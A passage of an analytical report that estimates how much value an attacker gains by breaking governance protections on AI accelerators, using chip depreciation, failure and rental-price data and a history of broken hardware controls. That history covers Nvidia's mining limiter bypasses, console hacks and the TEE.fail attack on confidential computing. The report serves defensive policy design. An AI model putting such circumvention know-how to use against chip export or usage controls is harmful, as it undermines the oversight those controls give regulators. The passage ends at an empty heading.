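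Cooper also argues that companies that assume too long a life for their equipment must eventually either shorten it, which raises later depreciation charges, or take a loss when they retire equipment early. In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Executives dislike explaining such charges to investors, which gives them some reason to be realistic. But this is a fairly weak check, because a company may not record the charge until years after it reported the inflated profits.

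He finds two real faults, both in the rules. First, changes apply only to later years, so a company's profits before and after a change are not comparable. Second, US rules, unlike international rules, do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. The standard example is an aircraft, whose engines and airframe can have different lives.

Using a single life for a whole AI installation can make the early depreciation charges too low, even when that life is a fair average. Suppose an installation costs $100, of which $60 is accelerators that last four years and $40 is other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives a charge of $15 plus $4, or $19 a year, while the accelerators last. The average life weighted by cost is 6.4 years, which gives a charge of about $15.60 a year. That average is also 60% longer than the life of the accelerators,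 which are the part an attacker wants.

### What had changed by late 2026

The server lifespans that companies stated had barely changed. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft reported any recent change in the latest annual reports that Sean compared, so the cuts Usvyatsky expected had not appeared.

Microsoft announced in July 2026 that it was extending the life of its data centre buildings from 15 years to 25 (Fortune, 2026). The change moves some future leases out of capital spending, so Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, although it planned to spend just as much. This doesn't affect how long chips last, but reading the lower forecast as a cut in chip purchases would distort an estimate like the one above.

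Duprey reports that rents for some older chips were rising in November 2026, when Nvidia was still describing supply as tight. This counts against Burry's short estimates of chip life, but Duprey doubts that it settles the accounting question, because Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the same month that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

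Some critics had also stopped disputing the six-year lifespan. Zeoli accepts that accelerators last that long but objects to charging an equal share of their cost each year. He calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 would earn half its six-year income in the first two years. He prefers a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits. For a six-year asset, the digits from one to six add up to 21, so the company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. For a $40,000 chip, the charge is about $11,400 in year one and $1,900 in year six, compared with $6,667 every year under the usual method. US rules would allow it, but no company in the industry uses it, according to Zeoli.

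### Using book life to estimate an attacker's payoff

Book life is evidence about L, but it covers servers in general. None of the filings Sean examined has a separate line for GPUs. They group accelerators with ordinary servers and network equipment, and a fleet with an average life of six years could easily contain accelerators that last four. An attacker who needs four years would then get nothing, rather than the third of the chip's value that would remain with a six-year life in the constant case.

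CoreWeave largely avoids this problem because its business is renting out accelerators, so its six-year figure is the closest in the table to a book life for accelerators alone. But that figure also affects CoreWeave's profits more than it would affect those of a company that earns most of its money from advertising or software.

All these companies gain from assuming a longer life, at least for a few years. According to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, even the most conservative finance chief feels pressure to follow competitors that have lengthened their estimates. Auditors must approve the estimate, but they can accept a wide range, as Amazon's and Meta's estimates show.

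Lenders have less reason to overstate a borrower's profits, but their terms give mixed evidence about how long chips last. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's credit agreements depreciate GPUs evenly to zero over six years. Zeoli, however, notes that lenders usually want loans backed by GPUs repaid within three to five years, while the customer's contract is still running. This seems to reflect caution about what the chips will earn afterwards, though it may reflect the length of the contracts just as much.

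Amazon's cut deserves more weight than any of the extensions, because it lowered Amazon's own profit and the company gave AI as the reason. Even so, Amazon only cut to five years. Someone estimating an attacker's payoff could reasonably start with an L of five to six years and treat three as a pessimistic case for the chip's owner. Choosing five or six makes little difference to the value left after an early break, but a three-year life would roughly halve what is left after two years.

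Book life doesn't provide a similar starting point for λ, the rate at which a chip's yearly value falls, because companies record the same depreciation each year regardless of what the chip earns.

The book life also covers only the time the current owner expects to use the equipment. A cloud company that is short of electricity may replace working chips early to free power for more efficient ones, and whoever gets the old chips can keep using them. For such a chip, even an honestly estimated book life would underestimate L.

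The companies also haven't had time to test these lifetimes on the accelerators they bought during the AI boom. A chip that went into service in 2023 with a six-year life will reach the end of it in 2029. Zeoli calculates that when a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger. Anything the companies know about six-year-old accelerators comes from the much smaller number they bought before 2021.

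## How long AI chips stay in use and what they earn as they age

Company accounts suggest that AI servers have a life of five or six years, but they do not show when chips fail, when owners retire them or how fast their earnings decline. Supercomputer logs, cloud retirement dates and rental prices are better evidence. They suggest that few chips wear out within six years, and that owners usually retire them because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

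### How often chips fail

The most quoted failure figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. According to Zeoli, faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. At that pace, those two causes would produce about nine stops a year for every hundred chips, which people often repeat as a 9% yearly failure rate.

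But Meta was counting interruptions to one very large job, not chips it threw away. A fault in any one chip can stop the whole job, and a restart often clears the fault. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that automated recovery kept the job doing useful work more than 90% of the time. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) traces 37 interruptions in one category to seven machines.

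The interruption rate also depends on how well the operator manages the machines. If each server holds eight GPUs, the Llama 3 job had about 3.8 unexpected stops per 1,000 servers per day, while the later job had 2.3. Faulty GPU computation fell from the most common cause to the fourth most common after Meta fixed specific faults and began isolating malfunctioning chips quickly.

The best record of replacements comes from Delta, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but the operators replaced only four chips, all because they would not start. They also replaced two H100s because of memory faults that the chips could not repair.

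Zeoli converts these counts to yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Both rates are very uncertain because so few chips were replaced. The H100 rate is based on two replacements, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips may also have had a lighter load than chips at an AI company, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

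Most memory errors don't put an A100 or H100 out of use, because both chips have spare memory. When a row of memory has an error the chip cannot correct, the chip replaces it with one of up to 512 spare rows at its next reset. If that fails, the chip can stop using the faulty area and end only the job that was using it. These two methods dealt with 92% of uncorrectable errors on Delta's H100s. But the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s without having more spare rows, and uncorrectable errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip. H100s may therefore age less well than A100s, though five months of data is too little to be sure.

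Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer provides a much larger sample. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied its 27,756 V100s from January 2020 to May 2022. They found double-bit errors, which the memory can detect but not correct, on 112 chips, or 0.4%. Zeoli cites the same share but spreads it over five and a half years, more than twice the study period. Over the actual period, the rate is about 0.17% a year, which is still very low. Chips are rarely retired after one such error, so the replacement rate is lower still. Of the 33 chips that had more than one double-bit error, Oak Ridge decommissioned 11.

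Double-bit errors on Summit did not become more common over those 2.4 years, so there was no sign of the fleet wearing out. But chips that had worked harder over their lives were more likely to have errors, which Oles and colleagues compare to the mileage on a car. Summit's chips seem to have been worked fairly lightly. Their average power use clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, whereas a V100 draws over 100 even on undemanding work. Zeoli's statement that they ran at over 80% utilisation probably describes how often users booked the machines, not how hard the chips worked.

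*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) finds that V100s and A100s have similar memory errors, so Summit's V100s are a reasonable guide to the A100. They are a weaker guide to the H100, which uses a newer type of memory.

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had a much worse record. The laboratory had replaced roughly 8,500 of Titan's 18,688 GPUs by early 2017, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues). Failures had become so frequent that Oak Ridge replaced chips before they failed, starting with those most at risk. It could not replace them all because Nvidia no longer made the part. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses Titan's records and reports that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or about 22%, had at least one serious failure over nearly seven years.

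O'Gara and colleagues cite *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) alongside their assumption of a three-year life. The study describes three rounds of repair work on Titan's GPUs, two of them on the mechanical assembly. This looks more like trouble with a particular product than normal chip ageing. Another product could have similar trouble, and it would harm an attacker who cannot get spare parts more than it harmed Oak Ridge.

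Ordinary chip failures hardly affect the estimate of remaining value. Suppose chips last six years, provide constant value while they work, and fail at 0.8% a year. If an attack is ready after four years, 33% of the value remains, the same as with no failures. Even at the mistaken 9% rate, about 27% would remain. A rough estimate can therefore treat N(t), the number of working chips, as constant unless the design has a known defect.

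### When clouds retire their chips

Cloud companies have offered older accelerators for about seven to nine years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 machines on 21 September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after about eight years. Zeoli says that the K80 left both clouds at about seven years old, and that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

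The exact ages depend on when the count starts. *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Azure announced that it would retire its K80, P100 and P40 machines in August and September 2023. Those chips came out between 2014 and 2016, which implies they were seven to nine years old, counting from release. Azure dropped the P100 three years before Google did, so the retirement date depended on the company as well as the chip.

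These ages count from a design's launch, but L counts from the sale of each chip. A V100 that Azure installed in 2020 would have worked there for only about five years before the 2025 shutdown. If a cloud keeps buying a design for two or three years after launch and retires it seven to nine years after launch, the last chips it bought will have served for perhaps four to seven years.

A cloud provider can retire a chip that someone else would still use, so the end of software support may be a firmer limit on a chip's useful life. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's architecture in version 13.0 of CUDA, the software that most programs use to run on its GPUs. Owners can stay on older versions, but new AI software increasingly won't run on their chips.

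Google says it runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Goedecke reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, so even the oldest were less than six years old at the time, and many were much younger. Amazon's claim therefore rules out a three-year life but is little evidence for or against an eight-year one.

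The opposite claim, that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years, has a weak source. Zeoli traces it to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet. Goedecke, who writes a software blog, doubts that the architect knew the actual failure rate, because someone who knew it could have given it.

A count of the chips a company still runs, broken down by age, would be better evidence than any of these statements. In November 2026 Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have and does not rent computing power to outsiders.

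Even a perfect table of this kind would mostly help estimate L. Rajgopal warns that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, if competitors can buy the same computation for much less. Likewise, a company's quick replacement of its chips doesn't show that the old ones lost their value. The prices customers pay for chips of different ages are better evidence for λ, the rate at which a chip's yearly value falls.

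### What old chips earn

Hourly rents are the closest public measure of what a chip earns. The figures below are from Zeoli, whose H100 spot prices up to early 2025 come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A spot price is what a customer pays to rent at short notice. The last column gives a continuous yearly rate of decline, like λ, so 0.5 means a fall of about 40% in a year and 0.2 means about 18%.

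| Chip and type of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Yearly rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, spot | Over $8 (summer 2023) | $4.77 (mid-2024) | About 0.5 |
| H100, spot | $4.77 (mid-2024) | $3.60 (early 2025) | About 0.5 |
| H100, spot | $3.60 (early 2025) | $2.75 (September 2026) | About 0.2 |
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | Rose 38% in five months |
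| A100 | $4.10 (2020) | $1.02 to $1.58 (2026) | 0.16 to 0.23 |

The H100's rent fell very fast at first and then much more slowly. Part of the early fall came from the end of a shortage, since buyers in 2023 were paying a large premium to get any H100s. From summer 2023 to September 2026, the rent fell at an average rate of about 0.33. The A100 figures cover twice as long and show a slower decline, even though they start from Amazon's cloud list price, which is probably higher than what other providers would have charged.

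Old chips became more valuable between October 2025 and March 2026. Providers ran out of H100s to rent on demand, and CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in the same quarter. After running costs of about $0.40 an hour, the hourly surplus from an H100 on a one-year contract rose by half, from $1.30 to $1.95. An attack on H100s that was delayed from October to March would therefore have unlocked more valuable chips.

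λ describes a chip's value after running costs, so these rates need adjusting. Subtracting about $0.40 an hour for those costs raises the A100's rate from 0.16–0.23 to 0.19–0.30 and the H100's average rate from 0.33 to 0.37.

Zeoli estimates what one H100 earns after running costs, assuming a company bought it in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented it out 70% of the time. By his estimate, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes about $12,000 a year for years four to six, at the 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour.

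On these figures, a break after two years leaves 50% of the six-year total, and a break after four years leaves 24%. The formula with λ = 0.3 and a six-year life gives 46% and 16%. The gap comes from the assumption that rents stay level in the last three years. If rents instead fall by 20% a year after year four, the shares become 46% and 17%, which nearly matches the formula.

All these prices come from a short and unusual period. Rajgopal points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. The H100 series starts in one shortage, which makes λ look too high, and ends in another, which makes it look too low, so the three-year average is more trustworthy than any single year.

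### When a chip stops being worth running

An owner should keep a chip running for as long as an hour of its work brings in more than the hour costs in power and upkeep, whatever the chip cost to buy. If the rent is now p, falls at a continuous rate g, and running costs stay at c, the chip stops paying after

ln(p/c) / g years.

The middle of Zeoli's price range for an A100 in September 2026 is $1.30 an hour. He puts running costs at $0.05 an hour for power and $0.36 for space in a data centre. The owner pays for the space even when the chip has no customer, so if it is rented 70% of the time, the cost per rented hour is $0.05 + $0.36/0.7, or about $0.56. If the rent keeps falling by 18% a year (g = 0.2), it will cover these costs for another ln(1.30/0.56)/0.2, or 4.2 years. By then the first A100s would be over ten years old.

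That is longer than Google or Microsoft kept any of the chips above, so the rule probably gives an upper limit. Upkeep may cost more as chips age, and customers may leave once new software no longer supports the chips. An owner with a limited electricity supply can also have a reason to remove a chip that still earns more than it costs to run.

Suppose a site has enough power for either 100 old chips or 50 new ones. After running costs, each old chip earns $0.90 an hour, or $90 an hour for all 100. Each new chip earns $4 an hour after running costs, but buying it costs the equivalent of $2 an hour, so the 50 new chips make $100 an hour. The owner makes more by replacing the old chips, even though every one of them is still profitable.

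However, new chips cannot always replace old ones in the same space, because, as Rajgopal notes, they may need new buildings, power and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives power constraints and older infrastructure as reasons why old GPUs remain profitable. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the design's launch. The contract is some of the strongest evidence that chips can stay in use for a long time, because a customer has committed money. The chips may be less than nine years old by then, depending on when CoreWeave bought them.

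A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in use longer. Normally, the price of new chips limits what customers will pay for old ones. If a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times as much work as an old one, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. When customers cannot get new chips, that limit disappears and they bid up the price of old ones. Owners also keep their old chips running because they have nothing to replace them with.

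By the formula, if the rent rises by a factor k and then resumes its usual decline, the chip's life grows by ln(k)/g years, whatever the chip costs to run. A 38% rise, like the one from October 2025 to March 2026, adds about 1.6 years if g is 0.2 and 0.9 years if g is 0.36. But if new supply pushes the rent back down to where it would have been without the rise, the owner earns more only until then, and the chip's life doesn't grow.

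### The claim that profits end after three years

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. His figures for the H100 show a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and a loss of over $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34% (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). Brightman agrees that the chips can physically run for much longer. He thinks they lose their value because each new generation does far more computation with the same power, which matters a great deal to companies short of electricity.

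Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. This is a sensible way to judge whether the chip was a good investment, but it is wrong for L because a chip can fail this test and still be worth running.

His own numbers seem to show this. The two returns imply an investment of about $26,300 in year two and $12,900 in year four, a drop of about $6,700 a year. If that drop is the yearly charge for the purchase price, adding it back turns the $4,400 loss in year four into a surplus of about $2,300. Profits fall quickly after that, so on Brightman's figures the chip might stop covering its running costs in year five. Zeoli, using rents from later in 2026, expects the chip to earn about $12,000 in year four.

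The research firm Alpine Macro took the other side in a December 2025 note, summarised in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). The firm argues, among other things, that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. This helps anyone who needs a fixed amount of computation, but its effect on rents is less clear. An old chip's rent depends on how it compares with new chips, which better software can also speed up.

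Alpine's argument about demand is stronger. Alpine expects demand for inference (running finished models) to grow much faster than demand for training. Inference rarely needs the newest hardware, so a customer can often use a larger number of old chips. Alpine also mentions strong demand from China, where buyers have fewer alternatives.

Rents rose over the following months, as Alpine's view would suggest. A shortage would have raised them even if old chips were poor substitutes for new ones, so the rise doesn't prove the view right for the long run. Still, customers were paying more for H100s that were over two years old, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year economic life.

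### Values to use for L and λ

The table gives low, middle and high estimates of the value left to an attacker, with L counted from the sale of the chip. It pairs a short life with a fast decline in rents because the faster rents fall, the sooner they reach the level of running costs.

| Case | L | λ | Value left after a break at 2 years | Value left after a break at 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
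| Low | 4 years | 0.4 | 31% | 0% |
| Middle | 6 years | 0.3 | 46% | 16% |
| High | 8 years | 0.2 | 59% | 31% |

The low case is close to what Brightman's figures imply when the purchase price is excluded. Its λ is slightly above the H100's average of 0.37 since 2023. It would suit a period when new chips are plentiful and power is scarce, so owners want to get rid of old hardware.

The middle case assumes a six-year life. This is the seven to nine years that clouds have kept a design on offer, less an allowance of one to three years between the design's launch and the sale of a typical chip. Most of the large companies also use a six-year book life, though that is weaker evidence. A λ of 0.3 is at the top of the A100's range and below the H100's average, and it fits Zeoli's figures for yearly earnings well if rents start falling again.

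For the high case, Google's old TPUs and CoreWeave's contract until 2029 make eight years of use plausible, and the running-cost rule would allow more. A λ of 0.2 is near the bottom of the A100's range. The H100's rent has fallen about that slowly since early 2025, but a shortage held it up for part of that time. Using this case for chips on sale in 2026 assumes that new supply will not push rents down sharply.

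A three-year life is too short even for the low case. The figure comes either from Brightman, whose estimate includes the purchase price, or from a guess based on failure counts that are not replacement rates. The main exception would be a product with a serious defect, like the GPUs in Titan, but a designer can't count on its product having one.

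## How long hardware protections have lasted before being broken

We still need T, the date on which a break works, for the remaining-value formula. Governed accelerators are too new to have a track record, so evidence must come from other products whose makers tried to control what owners could do with them. Those products' protections lasted from a day to more than twelve years.

| Product | Launch | First partial break | Full break | What attackers could still gain |
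|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 bank security module | By 2000 | 2000 to 2005, through its software | None known for the hardware | – |
| dbox2 pay-TV receiver | 2000 | – | 3 months after launch | Nearly everything |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006, for copied games | About 12 months after launch | Most of its life, since its successor came out in 2013 |
| Wii | 2006 | – | 1 month after launch | Nearly everything |
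| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | January 2010 | August to December 2010 | Several years as Sony's current console |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | – | March 2026, on the 2013 model only | Very little |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, versions 1 and 2 | February and May 2021 | March 2021 (by accident) and August 2021 (about 70%) | May 2022 | About four months of mining |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, version 3 | Early 2022 | May 2022 (90%) | – | About four months of mining |
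| Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 | 2023 | 2023 to 2024, on the processors it relies on | October 2025 | A third to a half of the value of a chip sold in 2023 |

A full break here means owners could do essentially everything the maker had tried to prevent. Several launch dates are accurate only to the year.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent for a governed accelerator is a limit that Nvidia put on its graphics cards. In early 2021, people were buying the cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid for computation, and Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060 would go on sale on 25 February. Its drivers, the software a computer uses to control the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

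Nvidia's mining limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060 first failed within three weeks of the card's release, when Nvidia mistakenly published a development driver in March 2021 that did not enforce it. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports that a card's mining speed rose from under 22 million calculations a second to over 41 million. The driver unlocked only one card per computer, so it was of little use to large miners. Nvidia withdrew it and on 18 May announced a second version of the limiter that covered more models (date from Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*).

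Deliberate attacks took longer. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) described a mining program that raised limited cards from 50% to 68–70% of full speed. On 8 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Independent testers confirmed the result on one model, though some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

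The two exceptions had a third version of the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reports that NiceHash got them to 90% of full speed on 19 May. That was eleven days after the second version was fully broken, but the cards had been on sale since earlier in the year, so the third version lasted up to four and a half months.

Miners installed all of these bypasses as software, without touching the card's hardware, so unlocking another card cost almost nothing. The case is good evidence of how long a software-enforced limit lasts against programmers who can make money by removing it, but much weaker evidence about a secret key that an attacker has to extract from a chip in a laboratory.

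Ethereum stopped paying miners on 15 September 2022, when a change called *The Merge* switched it to a system that didn't need their computation. By then, the full bypass had been available for 130 days. Nvidia removed the limiter about a month after the switch, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), which also notes that miners had struggled to make a profit for much of that year.

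The partial bypass was worth nearly as much as the full one. A miner who bought a card on 1 July 2021 with the second version of the limiter, which withheld 50 percentage points of the card's speed, had 441 days until the Merge. The partial bypass in August 2021 restored 20 of those points for 266 days, and the full bypass in May 2022 restored all 50 for the last 130 days. Together they recovered 54% of the computation that the limiter would have withheld, compared with 29% for the full bypass alone. Mining paid less in 2022, so the partial bypass was probably worth even more relative to the full one. For a licence that slows a chip down instead of stopping it, the date of the full bypass can therefore be the wrong value for T.

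The miners' gains ended because Ethereum stopped using mining after an upgrade called the Merge. Newer cards had not made the old ones useless, and without the Merge the unlocked cards could have kept mining for years. Ethereum's developers had long planned the switch, so miners knew that a bypass might not pay for long. By contrast, an attacker with a batch of accelerators faces no planned end to the demand for AI computation.

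The limiter was nearly broken another way. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands, but police apparently arrested its members first. Better physical security on a chip doesn't make theft or careless releases less likely, and either can happen in the first month.

### The Xbox One

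Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. The first public break came more than twelve years later, in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack at a conference. It gives complete control of the console. Pure Xbox (2026), a site for Xbox players, explains that an update cannot block the attack because it targets the permanent code that starts the console.

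The attack works only on the original 2013 model of the Xbox One and requires several difficult hardware changes to each console. TechSpot (2026) mentions speculation that developers will build an add-on chip that automates the hard part. But newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One, and the attack may now be most useful to people who want to preserve its games.

This is the best public evidence that obsolescence can protect a chip in its owner's possession. Microsoft achieved it in a mass-market console, after its previous two were broken in four and twelve months. If an accelerator resisted attack for twelve years, its protection would outlast even the eight-year life in the high case for L.

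However, the twelve years are counted from launch, not from the start of serious work. Gaasedelen said many people had dismissed the task as impossible, which suggests that few were trying for much of that time. A well-funded team that started in 2013 might have needed far less time.

### The PlayStation 3 and the hackers' motives

Most older consoles were broken much sooner. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), an article by a participant in that hacking scene, lists how long about a dozen locked devices lasted. The median is three months for the eleven with a definite figure. The dbox2, a pay-TV receiver, lasted three months, and the first iPad a day.

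Devices with better security generally took longer to break, with two exceptions that the article attributes to hackers' motives. Nintendo's GameCube was weakly protected but lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted about four years. Sony had let its owners install Linux, a free operating system, so the many hackers who wanted to run their own software had little reason to attack the console.

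Sony left the Linux option out of a new PlayStation 3 model in September 2009. The hacker George Hotz published a partial break in January 2010, and Sony removed Linux from older consoles in April. A commercial device that ran copied games went on sale in August. In December, the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues presented a much deeper break in *Console Hacking 2010*. They argued that the PlayStation 3 had really lasted 12 months, counting from when Sony closed it to Linux, which would be the same as the Xbox 360.

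Readers disputed this account of motives in comments on the article. Several insisted that most console hacks were for piracy, and one doubted that a company could have developed the August device in the four months after Sony's April change. That doubt is weaker if work began in September 2009, but nobody outside the company knows when it did. The PlayStation 3 could therefore have taken anywhere from one to four years to break.

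These attacks did not need large budgets. An experienced hacker in the comments estimated that the equipment for a celebrated attack on the original Xbox cost less than about $200. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the December attack on the PlayStation 3 exploited a mistake in Sony's use of cryptography, which Sony would find almost impossible to fix.

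### Confidential computing in servers

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect a cloud customer's private data during processing, even from the server's owner. The processor also signs an attestation, a message that lets the customer check remotely that the protections are on. A regulator who relies on signed location reports from a chip in someone else's data centre needs much the same guarantees.

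In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these features. The hardware for the first, Battering RAM, cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team worked. Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, affected only older servers. The third attack, TEE.fail, followed in late October and worked on newer servers, including those with Intel's Xeon 6 processors, as Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025). The security blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the TEE.fail attack at about $1,000.

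TEE.fail also affected AI chips. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use keys taken from the server's main processor to undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's accelerators and run AI workloads without the protections. Nvidia began shipping H100s with this feature in 2023, so the earliest were about two to three years old when TEE.fail came out. In the middle case from the previous section (L = 6 years, λ = 0.3), a chip of that age still has between a third and a half of its value left.

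*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that speed, one technician would need 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to repeat it on 100,000 machines. If each chip took a week, the work would take about 2,000 working years.

Intel responded that the product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. Schneier, a security expert, objects that such features exist precisely to protect against people with physical access. His standard is the right one for a governed accelerator, whose owner always has physical access. But Intel's position affects what we can infer about T from this case. If a maker has not tried to block a route, the two or three years before someone published an attack mostly reflect how long it took researchers to look, so a chip designed to resist physical attack should last longer.

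### What the public record leaves out

The table shows when each break was published. Researchers gain a reputation by publishing, but a government that has unlocked smuggled chips has good reason to keep its method secret. Hobbyists may also delay publishing. One commenter on the PlayStation article claimed that an early Xbox hack circulated among pirates for some time before its public release. A state with the same skills as the public researchers could therefore have a working break well before the published date.

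The effort attackers make also depends on the reward, as the GameCube and the PlayStation 3 suggest. A console costs a few hundred dollars, while a fleet of 100,000 H100s costs $4 billion at Zeoli's figure of $40,000 each. An attacker who stands to recover even a tenth of that can pay for a laboratory that no console hacker had. Equipment has also become easier to get. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a standard textbook, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson notes that clever outsiders now rent tools that once belonged only to well-funded organisations.

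A list of breaks leaves out products that nobody has broken, so it makes protections look weaker than they are. Until March 2026, such a list would have left out the Xbox One, and the longest time on it would have been four years, for the PlayStation 3. It would still leave out the later Xbox One models, which nobody has broken.

Anderson also describes the IBM 4758, which banks used to protect customers' PINs and which was the leading commercial device of its type in the early 2000s. His students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way to defeat the hardware. He and a colleague did find flaws in the banking software that most of its users ran. Anyone able to send the device commands could use these flaws to extract PINs or keys without breaking its physical protection.

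It would also be hard to copy the 4758's protection onto an accelerator. Its electronics sat inside a sealed, sensor-lined enclosure that erased the keys if anyone cut into it. An H100 gives off several hundred watts of heat that must escape, so designers would probably have to protect a small part of the chip instead of the whole board.

Some successful attacks are kept secret, and breaking an accelerator brings a larger reward than breaking most other products. Both are reasons to expect a state to break one faster than the public record suggests. But the record also leaves out products that were never broken, which is a reason to expect good protection to last longer. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is. For an open adversary with a large budget, the first two probably matter more.

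### Why a security certificate does not settle T

A designer might hope to get T from an independent laboratory, because Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, includes time among the factors it uses to rate how hard attacks are. The rules for smartcards and similar devices are in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft of version 2 from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agency's page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists the final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

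Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and more points mean a harder attack. They score the work of developing the attack separately from the work of repeating it on another device. The draft gives these points for time:

| Time required | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
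| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |

At every step above the first, the scheme assigns more points to per-chip work than to development time. If developing the attack reveals a master key that all the devices share, the scheme's equivalent of a design-wide break, repeating the attack earns no points.

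But the time scale barely distinguishes between the long attacks that matter for accelerators. An attack that takes five months gets the same score for time as one that takes five years, unless the evaluator judges the longer one "not practical". Evaluators can use the four-month step only when they have measurements to extrapolate from. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on an attack. A state that assigned 20 people to an attack for three years would do 240 times as much work as that test.

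An attack counts as "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful to the attacker. ENISA prefers to judge this case by case, but suggests three to five years if evaluators need a general figure, because issuers normally replace a generation of bank cards in that time. This is the planned-obsolescence argument again, but the same figures do not carry over to accelerators, because in the middle case a chip still has 29% of its value after three years and 7% after five.

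A high rating is still useful, since it shows that skilled people failed to find a cheap attack in a few months. But a test that short is weak evidence that the protection will last several years.

### Whether AI shortens the time to break

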